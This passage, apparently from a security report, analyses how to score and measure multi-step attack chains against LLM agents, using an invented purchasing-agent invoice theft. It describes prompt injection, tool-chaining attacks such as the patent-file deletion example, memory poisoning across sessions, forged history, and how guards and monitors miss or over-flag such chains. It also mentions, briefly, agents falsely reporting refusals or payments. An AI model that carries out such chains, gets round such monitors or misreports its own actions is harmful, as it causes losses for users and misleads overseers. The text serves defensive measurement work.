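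Suppose an agent looks up ten old invoices, and each harmless call scores 0.1. The run score would reach 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, so the software stops this run too, at the ninth call. Raising the limit to 0.7 would let the ten calls through and still catch the theft, but fourteen such calls score 0.77, which is more than the theft scores. No fixed limit can catch the theft and let every harmless run through if harmless runs vary in length.

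Both cases are invented, and the scores are not calibrated probabilities. Nobody has checked whether one in ten calls scored 0.1 is harmful. *CASEL* (2026) does this kind of check by fitting raw scores to outcomes on data set aside for the purpose, then combines the resulting probability of failure with the consequence of the step. Even if the scores were calibrated, 0.76 would not be the chance of theft, because the formula is the OR rule for attack graphs, where one success is enough, and the theft needs all three links. The run score is better understood as a measure of accumulated suspicion.

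Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, use the same formula to combine the risks of an agent's skills. They point out that the combined risk can approach 1 even when every skill has a low risk, and correct for this with an average weighted by how often the agent uses each skill. The table applies their correction to calls, counting each call once, and compares it with three other rules.

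| Rule | The theft | Ten harmless calls |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single score | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 1 minus the product | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Leshin and colleagues' average | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Plain sum | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Averaging the scores removes the false alarm, but with a limit of 0.6 it also misses the theft. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) uses the highest loss when several agents share a workflow. A limit of 0.5 on the highest score would catch the theft, but it would also stop every legitimate payment that scored 0.55.

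A different approach scores the combination of tools directly. *SciTrace* (2026), a safety system for scientific agents, adds 0.4 if the request is harmful, 0.4 if the combination of tools is risky and up to 0.2 for the tool call. It blocks anything that scores above 0.5. An unsafe payment call would score 0.2 alone and 0.6 as part of a risky combination. This avoids penalising long runs, but the system must first recognise the risky combination.

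### Setting the limit from past runs

A company can choose its limit by looking at earlier runs. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, combine step scores with the same formula, then have each past run audited for failures. Let n be the number of audited runs and α the share of future runs that the company is willing to let through with a failure. The chosen limit is the highest one for which

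(1 + failed runs that the limit would have accepted) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 past runs and α at 5 per cent, at most four failures may fall within the limit. With fewer than 19 runs, no limit qualifies.

The guarantee treats each run as a unit, so the steps inside it need not be independent, as they must be when an analyst multiplies separate success rates. However, future runs must resemble the audited ones. Opoku and Banahene offer a weighted version for gradual change. Their experiments mostly concern poor retrieval and faulty tool outputs, and a new kind of fraud could be unlike anything in the audited runs.

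*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets its limits from safe runs alone. It records the highest score in each safe run and chooses a limit that only a small share of those runs exceeds. This controls false alarms but does not cap the number of unsafe runs missed. On SafetyDrift, the benchmark used for training and calibration, DreamGuard flagged 3.7 per cent of safe runs and caught 96.3 per cent of unsafe ones. With the same limits on another benchmark, AgentDojo, it flagged 29.4 per cent of safe runs and caught 76.9 per cent of unsafe ones. The SafetyDrift percentages are all consistent with a test set of 27 safe runs, in which case 3.7 per cent is a single false alarm. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating on data from the system where the guard will run.

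### A shared budget for rare, costly outcomes

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, TAS, that gives a whole run one risk budget. Tail risk here means rare outcomes with very large losses, which an average can hide. If a proposed call has 200 possible outcomes, 189 with a loss of 1 unit and 11 with a loss of 30, the average loss is 2.6, but the average of the worst 11 is 30.

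TAS scores a call in three steps.

1. **Apply rules.** Words in the tool's name and inputs, signs of personal data or secrets, and outside addresses place the call in one of four levels, with a starting cost of 0.5, 2, 6 or 12. TAS multiplies this by 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending or 2.2 for an irreversible action. Personal data and outside addresses raise the cost further, and alarming words in the tool's name add up to 2.
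2. **Ask a model.** GPT-5-mini rates the call in its context, and TAS combines that rating with the rule-based cost.
3. **Estimate the tail.** TAS samples 200 possible outputs for the proposed action, works out a cost for each, and takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5 per cent.

The run starts with a budget of 20, and TAS subtracts the cost of each completed step. If the tail estimate for the next action is below the remaining budget, the action goes ahead. If the two are equal, the action goes ahead and the run then ends. If the estimate is higher, TAS rejects the action and has the agent try another. After several failed attempts, three in Pan and colleagues' example, TAS returns a safe standard reply and ends the run.

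We can apply the published rules to the purchasing agent, leaving out the model's rating and the sampling. We assume that the tools are named read_email, update_supplier and release_payment, and that nothing in their inputs triggers a warning.

| Call | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| read_email | 6 × 0.8 | 4.8 |
| update_supplier | 2 × 1.3 | 2.6 |
| release_payment | 6 × 2.2, plus up to 2 for its name | 13.2 to 15.2 |

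After the first two calls, 12.6 units remain, so TAS would reject the payment. It would allow an ordinary payment with no change to the record, because the total would be at most 20. But it would also reject a payment to an honest supplier that had changed banks, because the three calls would be the same. A second invoice in the same run would lead to a rejection too.

The rules also depend heavily on names. Reading an email scores higher than overwriting bank details because "email" is on the list of danger words. If the developer had called the payment tool send_payment, it would match two danger words and have a starting score of 12, and its total of at least 26.4 would always exceed the budget. A plain sum also penalises long runs. Fifty low-risk reads at 0.4 each would use up the whole budget of 20 units. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes the same fault in scores for an agent's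 design, where dozens of read-only tools can push a harmless agent into the highest risk tier.

*READY or Not* (2026) warns that estimates of tail risk are weak when few observations fall in the tail, and TAS bases each estimate on about 11 of its 200 samples. A set of 200 samples would miss an outcome with a one in 1,000 chance about 82 per cent of the time.

### False alarms and misses on AgentDojo

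Pan and colleagues tested TAS on AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built to measure prompt injection. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and an online bank. The agent gets one of 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a tool returns text containing an attacker's instructions. Pairing user tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 attack cases. Fixed checks, rather than a model's judgment, determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker reached the goal.

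The following results are for an agent using GPT-4o, an old model. Progent enforces written rules on tool calls, and GuardAgent uses a second agent to check the first. The other three are also research defences.

| Defence | Benign cases flagged | Risky cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| TAS | 36.68% | 3.93% |
| Progent | 37.28% | 46.51% |
| Firewall | 47.21% | 12.74% |
| GuardAgent | 65.07% | 5.04% |
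| DRIFT | 69.40% | 15.81% |
| AgentSentinel | 89.81% | 4.96% |
| No defence | 43.26% | 47.51% |

TAS has the lowest rate in both columns, but the last row shows a problem with the labels. An agent with no defence cannot flag anything, yet its false alarm rate is listed as 43.26 per cent. In every row, the first figure equals 100 minus the percentage of user tasks the agent completed, which Pan and colleagues report elsewhere. Tasks that GPT-4o failed on its own therefore seem to count as false alarms. The second figure equals the attack success rate, so an attack that the model ignored counts as caught even if the defence did not detect it. The table is good evidence that TAS reduced successful attacks without reducing completed tasks, but it can't establish how many benign runs TAS stopped.

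Suppose the purchasing agent handles 1,000 emails, one of them hostile. If TAS really did flag 36.68 per cent of benign cases, it would stop about 366 honest requests, and staff would have to find the real attack among them or leave suppliers unpaid. At 5 euros of staff time per false alarm and 8,400 euros per successful attack, TAS would save money only if more than about one email in 2,000 were hostile. If GPT-4o's own failures caused most of the unfinished tasks, suppliers would still go unpaid, but loosening the budget would not help.

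As expected, when Pan and colleagues raised the budget, the agent completed more tasks but more attacks succeeded. In tests on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, they also deliberately corrupted 10 per cent of the risk scores. The errors mainly reduced the share of tasks completed without an attack, which fell from 63.63 to 59.37 per cent, while average attack success rose only from 45.15 to 45.61 per cent.

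The attack success rates on that benchmark are also far higher than the 3.93 per cent on AgentDojo. With TAS in place, 40.35 per cent of attacks in the user's input and 45.65 per cent of those in tool outputs still succeeded against GPT-4o.

Other researchers report very different figures for the same defences. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) found that their system cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent with GPT-4o, even when it automatically approved every request for wider permissions. Pan and colleagues measured a fall of only one percentage point for Progent. Lin and colleagues report that GuardAgent flagged 30.6 per cent of safe runs on AgentDojo and missed 42.2 per cent of unsafe ones. They counted the guard's actual interventions, so their figures measure something different from Pan and colleagues'. The gap for Progent is harder to explain, though differences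 in its rules or in the attacks could contribute. Comparing percentages from separate papers is therefore not a sound way for a company to choose a defence.

The results also depend on the model. With GPT-5.2, 6.78 per cent of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, which completed 76.91 per cent of tasks. TAS cut the attack success rate to 1.36 per cent and left task completion almost unchanged at 76.43 per cent, but it had far fewer attacks to prevent.

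### What a running score has to remember

A single score is a poor record of a run because it doesn't show where data came from. After the purchasing agent changes the bank details, the most useful fact is that the new account number came from an outsider's email. The software needs that fact to distinguish a suspicious payment from a routine one, and a score of 0.46 doesn't include it.

Agents can more easily lose track of where data came from during long runs, because many summarise their history to save space. A summary might keep "the supplier's account is now X" but drop the email that X came from. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) proposes marking each of the user's messages as genuine when it arrives and keeping it unchanged through every summary, while the agent may condense everything else. Software can then check an action against the user's own words instead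 of a summary that an attacker's text may have influenced.

The software also needs to identify which actions cannot be undone. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives tools a penalty of 0 if they only read, 1 if their changes are reversible and 4 if they send data out, transfer value or act irreversibly. The paper concedes that these separate ratings miss tools that are dangerous only in combination. W2 is an example, because staff can correct the supplier record until the agent pays, but may never recover the money. The permitted risk should therefore be lowest just before the payment, regardless of the earlier calls' scores.

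The record should also include refused actions. *ClawSentry* (2026) stores the effects it has denied during a session and checks them before later actions, including those that use a different tool. Without such a record, the software would evaluate a second attempt at a denied payment as if it were the first.

Some of this memory can fade. DreamGuard smooths its signs of gathering risk with a moving average,

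mₜ = β × mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × pₜ,

where pₜ is the latest score and β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old evidence fades. It combines this average with a short window of recent scores and an estimate of immediate danger. In a test on a third benchmark, removing the average and the window lowered the share of unsafe runs caught from 77.2 to 70.1 per cent and slightly raised false alarms, so this memory did help. But if β were 0.9, a warning would lose half its weight after about seven calls, while the false account number would stay in the supplier record until someone corrected it. Suspicion about an odd sentence can reasonably fade, but a fact about stored data should last as long as the data does.

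### Chains that cross sessions or agents

Suppose the purchasing agent reads the email and changes the record on Monday, then pays the invoice in a new session on Friday. If the run score resets to zero for each session, Monday's session scores 0.46 and Friday's scores 0.55. Both stay below the limit of 0.6, although the same calls in one session would reach 0.76.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) puts attacks that store something in memory and take effect in a later session in a separate category. Leshin and colleagues cite a March 2026 demonstration in which Cisco researchers changed the behaviour of Claude Code, a coding agent, across sessions and projects by placing malicious instructions in its memory file. AgentDojo does not test such delayed attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues note that it does not yet cover a user who gives an agent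 several tasks over time without clearing its context. The comparison of TAS with other defences therefore has little bearing on Friday's payment.

Never resetting the score would also fail, because months of harmless calls would push it close to 1. A better solution is to attach the warning to the data, using the labels for untrusted values that Wu and colleagues recommend. The payment tool could then check the account number's label on Friday without needing Monday's score.

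The same applies when one agent handles mail and another makes payments. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a defence for groups of agents that share memory, scores an item's risk when an agent stores or retrieves it. When the item passes to another agent, the system carries forward any earlier restriction instead of relying on a fresh score. Shi and colleagues say Progent can apply one set of controls to the whole group or a separate set to each agent. They tested a single set because all the agents worked for the same user. Separate sets suit agents that belong to different departments, but then the payment department has to trust the mail department's labels or check the account itself.

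## Measuring how often a chain succeeds

The figure of 0.12 for the purchasing theft came from three invented success rates. The company could replace it with a measured figure by attacking a test copy of the agent many times and counting the thefts. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that reach their goal under stated conditions. The same agent can have a rate near zero or near 100 per cent depending on who attacks it, how many times they try, and what the tester counts as success.

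### Choices that change the rate

The tester first has to decide where in the chain to count successes. For the purchasing agent, the tester could count emails that the model obeys, false account numbers that reach a record, or payments to the outsider. With the illustrative rates for independent links, the success rates would be 30, 15 and 12 per cent respectively. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) counts successes at a single link, the agent's call to a malicious tool. Its average success rates for ten versions of the attack ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, but such a call may not lead to a loss.

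The measured success rate also depends on how many attempts are allowed. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested attempts to get harmful text out of chat models. One adaptive attack worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in 11.93 per cent of single attempts. The rate was 44 per cent when a request counted as a success if any of the permitted attempts worked.

A fixed attacker sends text prepared in advance, while an adaptive attacker reads the agent's responses and changes tactics. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single planted message with an adaptive attack spread over several messages. The success rate against GPT-5.1 was 2.08 per cent for the single message and 21.5 per cent for the adaptive attack.

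Attackers also differ in how they reach the agent. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a guard for agents that use tools. Without the guard, direct attacks succeeded in 1,127 of 1,882 cases (59.9 per cent) and indirect attacks in 382 of 2,488 (15.4 per cent). The purchasing theft is an indirect attack, because the outsider can only send an email for the agent to read.

### The STAC experiment

The best-known measurement of chains is *STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining), by Li, He and colleagues, first posted in September 2025 and later revised. Its 483 cases use simulated settings such as a bank, a travel service and an office workspace. Each case is a chain of two to six tool calls, and every call except the last looks harmless.

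In one example, a user asks an agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP file. The agent then deletes the original, since the ZIP file contains a copy. Finally, the user asks it to free space by deleting all ZIP files. Each request is ordinary, but the last one destroys the only remaining copy of the application. A check of the final call alone would not detect this, because deleting ZIP files is a routine way to free space.

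Li and colleagues tested agents running on eight models. An automated attacker had up to three turns to get the agent to make the final call, and could adapt after each response. The table shows the share of cases in which the attack had succeeded by each turn. The last two columns show GPT-4.1 with a defence.

| Turn | Average of eight agents | GPT-4.1 | With reasoning prompt | With ToolShield |
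|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80.0% | 87.4% | 58.6% | 68.5% |
| Second | 88.9% | 92.5% | 80.5% | 75.6% |
| Third | 91.2% | 93.4% | 86.7% | 78.1% |

Seven of the eight agents finished above 90 per cent. The exception, Magistral-Small, reached 77.8 per cent, partly because it sometimes lacked the ability to complete the task.

The reasoning prompt is an instruction for the agent to weigh harms against benefits, in light of the whole conversation, before every tool call. It lowered first-turn attack success by 28.8 percentage points, the largest initial reduction of any defence in the study, but most of this advantage had gone by the third turn. ToolShield, which adds safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks, remained more effective over later turns. However, those attacks took place in some of the same simulated settings as the tests, so ToolShield may work less well in unfamiliar ones.

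Li and colleagues also gave the attacker the exact wording of the reasoning prompt. The final success rate fell from 86.7 to 79.5 per cent, because the attacker openly tried to get round the prompt, which gave the agent more signs of an attack.

### What the 91.2 per cent leaves out

Li and colleagues supplied the earlier steps of each chain as conversation history, then asked the live agent for only the last one. In the patent example, the agent would begin with a record showing that it had already compressed the file and deleted the original. The 91.2 per cent figure is therefore close to the chance of the last step given the earlier ones. As with the purchasing theft, the chance of the whole chain is that chance multiplied by the chance of the earlier steps. If a live agent completed the earlier steps only half the time, the end-to-end rate would be about 46 per cent. It may complete them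 much more often than that, since they look harmless, but Li and colleagues did not measure how often. They say that a fully live test would help to show the difference.

They also argue that the supplied history is a realistic part of the attack. Someone who had taken over a user's account could invent an earlier conversation, and some agent software accepts old message logs. An outsider who can only email the purchasing agent can't supply a false history in either way.

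To see how much the history helped, Li and colleagues tried a single request with the same final goal on the 390 cases set in four of the more complex environments. The single request succeeded in 72.8 per cent of cases, compared with 95.1 per cent for the full method. The history probably accounts for much of the gap, though the full method also had up to three turns instead of one.

Two other conditions favour the attacker. The benchmark includes only chains that worked when an automated checker ran them, so the rate excludes plans that would have failed for practical reasons. The attacker also speaks as the agent's user, so STAC provides no estimate for W1, the chance that the purchasing agent will obey a stranger's email.

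The chains are short, too, with 85 per cent containing two or three calls. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for longer tasks, runs with tool-chaining attacks average 17.9 calls. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) warns more generally that existing tests with several turns or tools may not represent how a real attack unfolds.

### Attackers who cannot see the data

In the simulated settings, the system that planned the attacks knew every tool and could see the users, files and account balances. Li and colleagues ran a second test on real file and browser tools, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. In this test, the attacker knew what the tools did but not what data they held. The full method succeeded in 35.5 per cent of 139 scenarios. An attacker that had to improvise, without a chain prepared and checked in advance, succeeded in 12.5 per cent of 32 tasks.

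The paper describes both figures as results for the same 32 tasks, but its detailed table lists the first as a result for the larger set. The arithmetic supports the table, since no whole number of successes out of 32 gives 35.5 per cent. The smaller figure represents only four successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 28 per cent. The improvising attacker succeeded on 21.1 per cent of all 356 tasks in the collection.

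Li and colleagues attribute most of the drop from 95.1 to 35.5 per cent to the missing information. Real permission limits and failed tool calls also contributed. The agent refused in only 3.6 per cent of cases, so its caution contributed little. The researchers treat 35.5 per cent as an approximate lower limit for an external attacker, but their own improvising attacker succeeded less often, and an outsider who could only plant text might succeed even less often than that.

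The result also depends on the grader. The 35.5 per cent came from a GPT-4.1 judge, but a second model marked 52.9 per cent of the same runs as complete. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) uses a looser rule, counting an attack as successful if the agent's final response does not refuse. That rule would give a success rate of roughly 96 per cent for these runs, even though many of the attacks failed.

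### STAC compared with MT-AgentRisk

MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark that a different team published in 2026, also splits a harmful task into several turns. In a comparison labelled as covering 390 cases, Li and colleagues report a success rate of 53.2 per cent for MT-AgentRisk's method and 95.1 per cent for STAC. The comparison used the same four simulated settings for both methods, but different attacks. MT-AgentRisk's method produced only 124 usable attacks in those settings, so its 53.2 per cent represents 66 successes out of 124.

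MT-AgentRisk plans its attacks from descriptions of the tools, without running the tools, and names general kinds of tool, such as a file system, instead of exact calls. Li and colleagues wrote a program to match these plans to the tools in their settings, mainly by looking for similar words. Some of the converted attacks used the wrong inputs or needed tools that did not exist. STAC's checker had already repaired or removed such faults from STAC's chains.

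The judge considered MT-AgentRisk's prompts harmful in 27.4 per cent of cases and STAC's in none. But agents refused only 5.6 per cent of the MT-AgentRisk attacks, so refusals explain little of the 46.8 per cent that failed. Much of the gap between the two methods' success rates probably reflects attacks that could not have worked as written, so it is weak evidence that agents resist one style of attack better than the other.

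### Results on newer models

The newest models that Li and colleagues tested date from mid-2025, and GPT-4.1 is from April of that year. Jiang and colleagues used a similar chaining attack on somewhat newer models. Their attacker led the agent through each call during the test, so their result is closer to an end-to-end rate. They also tested task injection, in which the attacker can only plant text in content that the agent reads.

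| Model | Tool chaining by a hostile user | Task injection through planted text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3% | 0.0% |

The newer models resist planted text much better than GPT-4o, but two of the three are no better at resisting a user who leads them through a chain. The columns are not a controlled comparison, because chaining attacks had up to 20 turns and injection attacks had up to five. The second column is more relevant to the purchasing agent. A company that took 94.6 per cent as the risk from a hostile supplier email would greatly overestimate that risk for GPT-5.1.

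Researchers have tested 2026 models against other attacks. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) pitted models against one another over several turns. Attacks succeeded in 7.94 per cent of contests against Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.52 per cent against GPT-5.4. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested agents that control physical devices and found much higher success rates against GPT-6 Astra, from 72.22 per cent at low reasoning effort to 94.29 per cent at high effort. Neither study used STAC's chains, so they don't show whether those chains would still succeed around 90 per cent of the time against 2026 models.

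### Repeated attempts

An outsider who fails once can send another email. The OR rule for attack graphs also applies here, because one success is enough. If each email has an independent 0.12 chance of causing the theft, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or 92 per cent. The outsider needs about eight emails on average to succeed once.

When attempts tend to fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than if they were independent. For example, small differences in prompts and models might make one purchasing agent in five susceptible. If 60 per cent of an attacker's emails succeed against a susceptible agent and none succeed against the others, the average success rate for one email is 12 per cent. Sending more emails raises the chance of success only against the susceptible agents.

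| Emails sent to one agent | Independent attempts | One agent in five susceptible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 47% | 20% |
| 10 | 72% | 20% |
| 20 | 92% | 20% |

A company can learn which column is closer to its own case by attacking its own agent repeatedly, but not from an average over many agents.

The STAC results show some of this clustering. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded on the first turn in 87.4 per cent of cases. Two more independent attempts with the same chance of success would have raised the total to 99.8 per cent, but it reached only 93.4 per cent after the third turn. The attacker won 40 per cent of the remaining cases on the second turn and 12 per cent of those left on the third, by which time most of the easy cases had gone. All three turns were in the same conversation, so an attacker who started a new one for each attempt might do better or worse.

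Measuring success over repeated attempts can also hide the benefit of a defence. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates that a warning in the prompt lowered the chance of at least one success in ten attempts from 99.8 to 99.5 per cent on a small open model. If the attempts were independent, those figures would correspond to about 46 and 41 per cent for a single attempt. The warning noticeably reduces the risk from one email but barely hinders an attacker who can send ten, so limiting the number of attempts could reduce the risk more.

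### How many runs a rare chain needs

Suppose the company attacks its agent 100 times and no money moves. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 100 runs, the limit is 2.95 per cent, or about 3. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs.

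| Runs with no success | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

At a success rate of 3 per cent, 100 hostile emails would lead to three thefts on average, a loss of 25,200 euros if each invoice were for 8,400 euros. A test of 100 runs with no successful attacks does not rule out this rate.

The runs also need to be independent. Sending ten emails ten times each gives 100 runs, but if the agent responds to the same email in the same way every time, they provide little more information than ten runs, for which the upper limit is 26 per cent. This can easily happen when testers turn off the randomness in the model's choice of words, as Li and colleagues did for their agents. The test emails must also resemble what a capable attacker would send, because a thousand failures with crude forgeries give no useful limit on how often a skilful one would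 succeed.

Small samples can mislead even when some attacks succeed. In one scenario in *Adaptive Adversaries*, the agent had to protect a secret. GPT-5.4 revealed it in one of 15 contests, a failure rate of 7 per cent with a 95 per cent interval of 1 to 30. It then failed in 6 of 60 contests in a repeat, and in 14 of 60 when Claude Opus 4.6 was the only attacker. As the agent, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 9 of the first 15 contests, but its average failure rate over all scenarios was 7.94 per cent, so a company whose agent holds secrets would learn very little from that average.

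When a chain rarely succeeds, testing it one link at a time takes fewer runs than testing the whole chain. Suppose each of three links succeeds one time in ten once the earlier links have succeeded. The whole chain succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, so 100 complete runs have a 90 per cent chance of producing no successes. The tester could instead run the first link 100 times, save the roughly ten states in which it succeeded, and restart from those states many times to test the second link, then do the same for the third. Multiplying the three success rates gives an estimate for the whole chain.

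STAC similarly supplies a history for the last link, but a language model wrote the user's side of it. States saved from successful attacks would be better because they would preserve any dependence between W1 and W2. But with only ten saved states, one odd email could distort the result.

### Checking the harm instead of the agent's answer

An agent may carry out a request and then report that it refused, or claim to have made a payment that never went through. ChainFuzzer avoided this problem by requiring evidence at the risky function. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a much wider range of harms with a system called VERA.

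VERA drew on about 800 research papers to list 124 kinds of risk, 77 attack methods and 30 kinds of working environment. Combining them produced 39,078 possible goals for an attacker, from which VERA built 1,600 test cases. Each case runs in an isolated copy of services such as email, code hosting and payments. An automated attacker has up to ten turns, and a small program written for that case then checks whether the harm occurred. The program first checks the state of the services for evidence such as a changed record or a completed transfer. If that evidence isn't enough to decide, it checks the log of tool calls. It relies on the agent's reply only when the reply is itself the harm, for example because it reveals a password.

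Feng and colleagues tested four widely used agent programs.

| Test | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw | Hermes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker writes the user's messages | 95.2% | 91.1% | 82.8% | 93.4% | 90.6% |
| The attacker also alters tool results | 93.1% | 95.8% | 89.1% | 97.8% | 93.9% |
| No attack, legitimate task completed | 80.1% | 69.1% | 58.0% | 74.8% | 70.5% |

The high rates are stronger evidence than a model's opinion, because a success requires a harmful result that the program can confirm. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2026) uses weaker evidence. GPT-4o answers five to seven yes-or-no questions about each conversation, people review the high scores, and findings they confirm get 10 per cent more weight. The resulting "governance risk" of 56.25 per cent is an average score, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

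A language model writes each of VERA's checking programs, and a mistake in one would affect every run of that case. The program also runs only when the automated attacker reports success, so VERA misses any harm that the attacker does not detect. The published rates could therefore be lower than the true ones.

The first and last rows count different outcomes, so the 20-point difference between them doesn't show how much an adaptive attacker adds, although Feng and colleagues interpret it that way. An attack succeeds if it makes one harmful change, while a legitimate task may need several correct results. Measuring the benefit of adaptation would require running the same attacks with a fixed script.

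The agents used several models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and GLM-5.2, but the study does not give separate rates for them. The study also tests more than chains, since splitting a task into steps is only one of its 11 groups of attack methods. However, half the runs involved 11 or more tool calls.

The largest difference from the purchasing agent's case is that the attacker writes the user's messages in both kinds of attack, so neither rate applies to an outsider who can only send an email. The company could still use the same method by setting up a test supplier with an unpaid invoice, sending the agent a forged email, and checking the payment records for a transfer to the false account.

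## Whether the scores are consistent and predict harm

A company that knows how often the purchasing theft succeeds can start to check the scores it gave the agent. Scores are consistent if different assessors give the same weakness the same number, and predictive if weaknesses with higher numbers cause more harm. Consistency alone doesn't show that a score predicts harm, because assessors would also agree on a score based on the length of a weakness's name. But a score that varies with the assessor can't predict harm well, because much of the difference between two numbers comes from who assigned them.

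### How often CVSS assessors disagree

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had been scoring vulnerabilities with CVSS for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant used version 3.1 to score four vulnerabilities from a set of eight, based on short descriptions. The researchers focused on three metrics that experienced users had called contentious, and based the correct answers on FIRST's published examples.

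| Metric | Vulnerability | Correct value | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Flaw in Google Chrome | Network | About 70% |
| Attack vector | Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | Local | About 60% |
| User interaction | Script delivered by a malicious link | Required | 76% |
| User interaction | Script stored on a web page | Required | 58% |
| Scope | The two script flaws | Changed | About 40% |
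| Scope | Three other flaws | Unchanged | About 60% |

About 60 per cent of participants chose Unchanged for scope every time, whether or not it was correct. One participant wrote that asking 10 people for their opinion was like tossing a coin 10 times.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate, but about 30 per cent of participants had never read them. Together, the personal factors explained only 12 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and Wunder and colleagues suspect the metrics and their documentation are mostly to blame.

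Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their earlier vulnerabilities, mixed with two new ones, and 68 per cent gave a different severity rating. This apparently means that they changed at least one of their two ratings, because 51 of the 118 ratings (43 per cent) changed. Of these, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants had not become consistently stricter or more lenient.

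The survey may overstate the disagreement in published scores. Wunder and colleagues chose metrics known to cause trouble, and assessors at work usually know more about a vulnerability and often have colleagues review their scores. However, Wunder and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi, in which most of the vulnerabilities were chosen at random. In that study, 38 per cent of ratings under CVSS version 2 differed in severity from the NVD's.

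Scorers could also disagree on all three contentious metrics for the purchasing agent. The metrics depend on whether the mail reaches the agent directly or through a separate program, whether an employee starts each run, and whether the payment tool comes under a different security authority. The chain could therefore get any of eight scores on the entry-link reading.

| | UI Required, scope Unchanged | UI Required, scope Changed | UI None, scope Unchanged | UI None, scope Changed |
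|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector Network | 6.5 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Attack vector Local | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 7.1 |

Four of these are Medium and four are High. Suppose 70 per cent of assessors choose Network, 60 per cent choose Required and 60 per cent choose Unchanged, roughly as in the survey. If each assessor makes the three choices independently, two assessors will put the theft in different bands about half the time.

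### Weaknesses that are harmless alone

Two of the eight vulnerabilities in the survey help an attacker only when combined with something else. In one, a server reveals which software version it runs. In the other, a login cookie lacks the HTTPOnly flag, which would stop scripts from reading it. The chain Quarkslab found depended on a similar gap.

CVSS gives a weakness with no impact a score of 0, but only 9.2 per cent of participants gave the server weakness a 0, and only 7.1 per cent gave the cookie weakness a 0. The NVD had scored them 5.3 and 6.1. One participant, who thought a calculated score was too high, entered Physical as the attack vector only to lower the severity to Low. Ratings of the cookie weakness varied more than those of any other, and 15 of the 27 people who rated it again changed their answer.

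These results matter for chains because many links are weaknesses of this kind. W3 does no harm while the supplier records are correct, so a strict assessor could score it 0. The earlier score of 4.4 was for a case where the account number was false. Wunder and colleagues want FIRST either to explain how to score such weaknesses or to rule them out. Ruling them out would make the CVSS list tidier, but the company would need somewhere else to record W3.

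### From scope to subsequent systems

CVSS 4.0 replaced scope with separate ratings for vulnerable and subsequent systems, but the boundary between systems can still be unclear. In the forum thread *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a developer of the wiki software XWiki asks how to fill in the new ratings. In its example of a malicious script on a SharePoint site, FIRST rates the impact on the user's browser, a subsequent system, as Low and the impact on the site's confidentiality as None. But according to the description, the attacker could read content without authorisation, and could change permissions and delete content in the victim's name.

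XWiki's developer also considers attacks that run code on the server. Under version 3, the developer had treated access to data outside the wiki as a change of scope. FIRST's closest version 4.0 example treats the whole web server as one system, so the same access would not count as harm to a subsequent system. The developer proposes following FIRST's examples, but asks whether others agree and asks a language model to explain the SharePoint score. The company with the purchasing agent must likewise decide whether its payment service is part of the same system as the agent.

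AIVSS takes a CVSS 4.0 score as input, so these disagreements carry over, and assessors must also judge ten more factors. It is unclear whether several people have ever independently scored the same agent with AIVSS. Hossain and colleagues found wide disagreement between language models acting as judges, but those models scored with SARS. A study of AIVSS should report agreement on each factor as well as on the final score, because disagreements can cancel out in the total. For example, two assessors could both give the purchasing agent a factor sum of 4.5 while disagreeing about its autonomy and its memory.

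### Predicting attacks on ordinary software

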